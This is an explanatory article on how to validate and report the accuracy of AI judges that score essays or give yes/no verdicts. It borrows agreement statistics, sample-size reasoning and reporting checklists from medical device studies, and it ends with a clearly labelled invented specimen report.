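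The same arithmetic applies to essays. Suppose two teachers are equally accurate and the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of 5, so each teacher's errors have a standard deviation of 5/√2, or 3.5. Even a judge that made no errors would have limits of ±6.9 marks when compared with one teacher, so no judge could be shown to meet a tolerance of 5 marks this way. A judge as accurate as a teacher would have limits of ±9.8. Averaging four teachers' marks would narrow the error-free judge's limits to ±3.5.

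According to *Validation of Omron HBP-1300 professional blood pressure monitor based on auscultation*, the American blood pressure standard also requires that the human observers' simultaneous readings never differ by more than 10 mmHg. Essay markers are rarely that consistent. *BenGER* cites a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for each exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

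### Choosing and scoring the cases

The main sample should be a random selection of the cases the judge will score in use. A team can then add cases near decision thresholds, where small errors matter most. The judge's scores are a convenient way to find these because they are available before any human marking. But this method misses essays that deserve a borderline mark if the judge scored them very differently, so it can't replace the random sample.

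*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (2013) shows how to oversample difficult cases carefully. Oster, Carney and colleagues chose 240 biopsies to study how well pathologists agree, and deliberately included extra cases of two diagnoses that are rarer, harder and important for treatment. They planned to adjust the results to match how common each diagnosis is.

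That adjustment can matter a lot. Suppose 10% of essays are near the pass mark, but they make up half of the sample. If the judge makes intolerable errors on 20% of the essays near the pass mark and 6% of the others, the rate in the sample is 13%. The rate in use is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 6% = 7.4%

At least two people should score every case without seeing the judge's score or each other's. In *BenGER*, three reviewers graded each solution without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Oster and colleagues had three experts diagnose each biopsy separately, then discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. The consensus is a better reference, but only the separate diagnoses show how much the experts disagreed.

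The judge should also score every case at least twice, using the same model version, prompt and settings that it uses in practice. The team should not have used any of the cases to write the prompt. If the team corrects any scores after comparing them, as AlGhamdi did, the report should give the results from before and after the corrections.

### What to report for scores

For a judge that gives numerical scores, the results should include:

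1. the bias, with its 95% confidence interval
2. both limits of agreement, with their intervals, and the difference plot
3. the share of cases with an error larger than the tolerable one
4. the same figures for each important subgroup and near each decision threshold
5. the same figures for one person compared with another, and for the judge compared with itself
6. every individual score, if privacy allows

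The third item is the easiest to understand, especially on short scales. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* compared doctors' and patients' satisfaction ratings on a five-point scale. For one question, the limits were −1.0 and 1.7, and the paper calls the upper limit too wide. Yet the two ratings were within one point of each other in 96.8% of pairs, compared with only 87.8% for another question.

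A validation report needs to label its intervals clearly. The text of Al-Abassi and colleagues' paper gives the limits of agreement for pressures above 12 mmHg as about −0.6 and 0.05, but those figures are the confidence interval for the bias. Their table gives the actual limits, −3.3 and 2.7. Anyone who relied on the text would think single readings were several times more accurate than they are.

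Subgroup results should also show which groups had too little data to support a conclusion. *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population* reports that the monitor met the international standard overall. But only 7.9% of the participants had an arm circumference over 39 cm, instead of the required 20%, so the paper states that the monitor is not validated for such people. Similarly, a report on an essay judge could state that the judge is not validated for students who write in a second language if the sample included only a few of them.

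### How many cases

With the standard error given earlier (√3 × spread / √n), each limit's 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 × spread / √n in each direction. With 100 cases, it extends about a third of the spread each way. Gerke mentions "at least 100 subjects" as an older rule of thumb. For the eight-essay judge, whose spread was 2.07 points, estimating each limit to within half a point would take 198 essays.

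A better method is to start from the tolerable error. Suppose it is 10 marks and the judge has no bias. To show that the limits are tolerable even at the outer ends of their intervals, the study needs

1.96 × spread + 3.4 × spread / √n ≤ 10

| Spread | Smallest number of cases |
|---|---|
| 4 marks | 40 |
| 4.5 marks | 168 |
| 5 marks | About 7,200 |
| 5.2 marks | No number is enough |

These are minimums. A study of exactly this size would fail more often than not, because chance can push either limit outwards. A study with three times as many cases would have roughly an 85% chance of passing. A pilot study can provide a first estimate of the spread, and may show that the judge has no chance of passing.

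The formula assumes the cases are independent. For Al-Abassi and colleagues' 388 pairs, it gives an interval that extends 0.24 mmHg either side of each limit, which matches theirs. But the pairs came from only 21 patients. If all of a patient's readings shared the same error, there would effectively be 21 cases, and the interval would extend 1.03 mmHg either side. The true uncertainty is somewhere between the two.

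The same problem arises when a sample includes several essays by one student or several marks for different criteria on one essay. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole pieces of work rather than single verdicts.

### The version for yes/no verdicts

For yes/no verdicts, the team should set two tolerable error rates, one for wrongly passing a case and one for wrongly failing it. The report should give both measured error rates with their intervals, along with the four counts behind them (the confusion table).

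*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, gives an example with 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a heart disorder.

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 160 | 40 |
| No disorder | 100 | 700 |

The test is right 86% of the time, but it misses 20% of the people with the disorder, and 38% of its positive results are wrong. The 38% depends on how common the disorder is. If only 2% of people had it, and the test's error rates for people with and without it stayed the same, 88% of the positive results would be wrong. A company that uses a judge to flag dangerous conversations therefore needs to estimate how common such conversations are in actual use.

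The precision of each error rate depends on how many cases of the relevant kind the sample contains. If 2% of conversations are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 dangerous ones. Even if the judge catches all 20, it might miss up to 14% of dangerous conversations in general. Getting that figure down to 3% takes about 100 dangerous conversations.

If the verdict comes from a score and a cutoff, the report should show how error rates change with distance from the cutoff. If there is no score, people can mark the cases they find borderline, as Oster and colleagues' experts did.

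If a judge checks several criteria, the report should give results for each one. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet and a hard one that 5% meet. The judge's kappa is 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. They put the kappa for the pooled verdicts at about 0.85, which would hide the judge's poor performance on the hard criterion. The report should also include how often the judge declined to give a verdict and how the team counted those cases.

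### The version for probabilities

A report on probabilities should include the calibration curve, with the number of cases behind each point, and the Brier score. It should also give both for each group the team named in advance, such as long answers or particular topics. If the team also searched for badly calibrated groups, the team should test any it found on new cases.

The team can show how unstable single probabilities are by rerunning the judge with the same prompt and with rewordings that keep its meaning. The most useful figure is the share of cases that cross the threshold for action between runs, since changes far from the threshold may be harmless. A team that recalibrates the judge should also repeat the recalibration on resampled data and report how much individual probabilities change.

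Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their tests because most providers don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to words. A team can still test the confidence given in a judge's answer.

### Where existing advice differs

The table compares two sets of advice on AI judges, the methods used in *BenGER*, and two sources from medicine. GRRAS stands for the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, which Oster and colleagues applied to their biopsies.

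| | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues | *BenGER* | GRRAS | Lists compared by Gerke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable error on one case, set in advance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Size of single errors | No | No | Average absolute error | Not specified | Limits of agreement |
| Confusion table for yes/no verdicts | Yes | No | No | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Repeated scoring | No | At least 3 runs | 3 runs | Yes | Yes |
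| Reason for the sample size | No | No | No | Yes | One list of seven |

Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-item checklist is the best guide to validating yes/no verdicts. It helps much less with numerical scores, which it mostly leaves out. For these, they suggest that three kinds of correlation may all be informative, but none of them measures the size of the errors. They also acknowledge that the checklist assumes reliable human labels.

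Norman and colleagues recommend a chance-corrected coefficient, such as kappa, as the headline figure. They also advise swapping the order of the answers, running the judge at least three times at temperature zero, using at least two benchmarks, and checking very repeatable judges for position bias. This is a sensible minimum for choosing a judge that compares pairs of answers, but these checks reveal little about the reliability of single verdicts. Their measure of position bias, for example, is an average. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's preference for one position was only 4.7 percentage points from an even split, yet swapping the answers changed 12.7% of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues also measured how often swapping changed the verdict, but their protocol doesn't require it.

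The advice to use two benchmarks also conflicts with the clinical guidelines, under which researchers should specify the population they care about. Norman and colleagues found that judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks, so good results on two of them are limited evidence about a third task, and a sample of the team's own cases is better. Similarly, temperature zero is the right setting for the test only if the team will use it in practice.

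*BenGER* gives a separate reason for each of its statistics. Correlations test whether the judge puts solutions in the right order, kappa tests its pass/fail decisions, and the intraclass correlation measures how reliable the human reviewers are. The paper also includes the average absolute error because a judge can correlate well with people and still give marks far from theirs. The main criterion is the replacement test of Calderon and colleagues.

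The results show why the report needs that last figure. Over 45 solutions, the judge's bias was −0.01 points out of 100, but its average absolute error was 10.8. The limits of agreement must therefore be at least 21 points either way. The three human reviewers did no better. Their highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. That may justify using the judge in place of one reviewer, but it doesn't make an individual score from either accurate.

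The clinical lists cover single errors best but include little on yes/no verdicts. GRRAS is broader. It includes items on explaining the sample size, describing the raters and discussing the practical relevance of the results, but none on stating beforehand what result would be good enough. Oster and colleagues suggest adding a description of where the cases came from and an explanation of how the researchers established the reference diagnosis. Both would be useful for AI judges too.

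### A specimen report

All the data in this example are invented. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and differences are the judge's mark minus the teacher's. A full report would also include the difference plot and the individual marks.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Use | Marking first-year history essays out of 100, with a pass mark of 40 |
| Tolerable error | 10 marks, agreed before marking |
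| Cases | 200 random essays, plus 100 that the judge scored 35 to 44 |
| Reference | One of two teachers, chosen at random for each essay |
| Bias | +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.3) |
| Limits of agreement | −11.8 (−13.2 to −10.3) and 12.6 (11.1 to 14.0) |
| Errors over 10 marks | 22 of 200, or 11% (7% to 16%) |
| One teacher against the other | Limits ±10.0; 10 of 200 differences over 10 marks |
| Judge's first run against its second | Limits ±4.9 |
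| Second-language students | Bias −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.7); 6 of 40 errors over 10 marks |
| Near the pass mark | 18 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails among the 100 extra essays |
| Decision | Not accurate enough to mark alone, and too harsh on second-language students |
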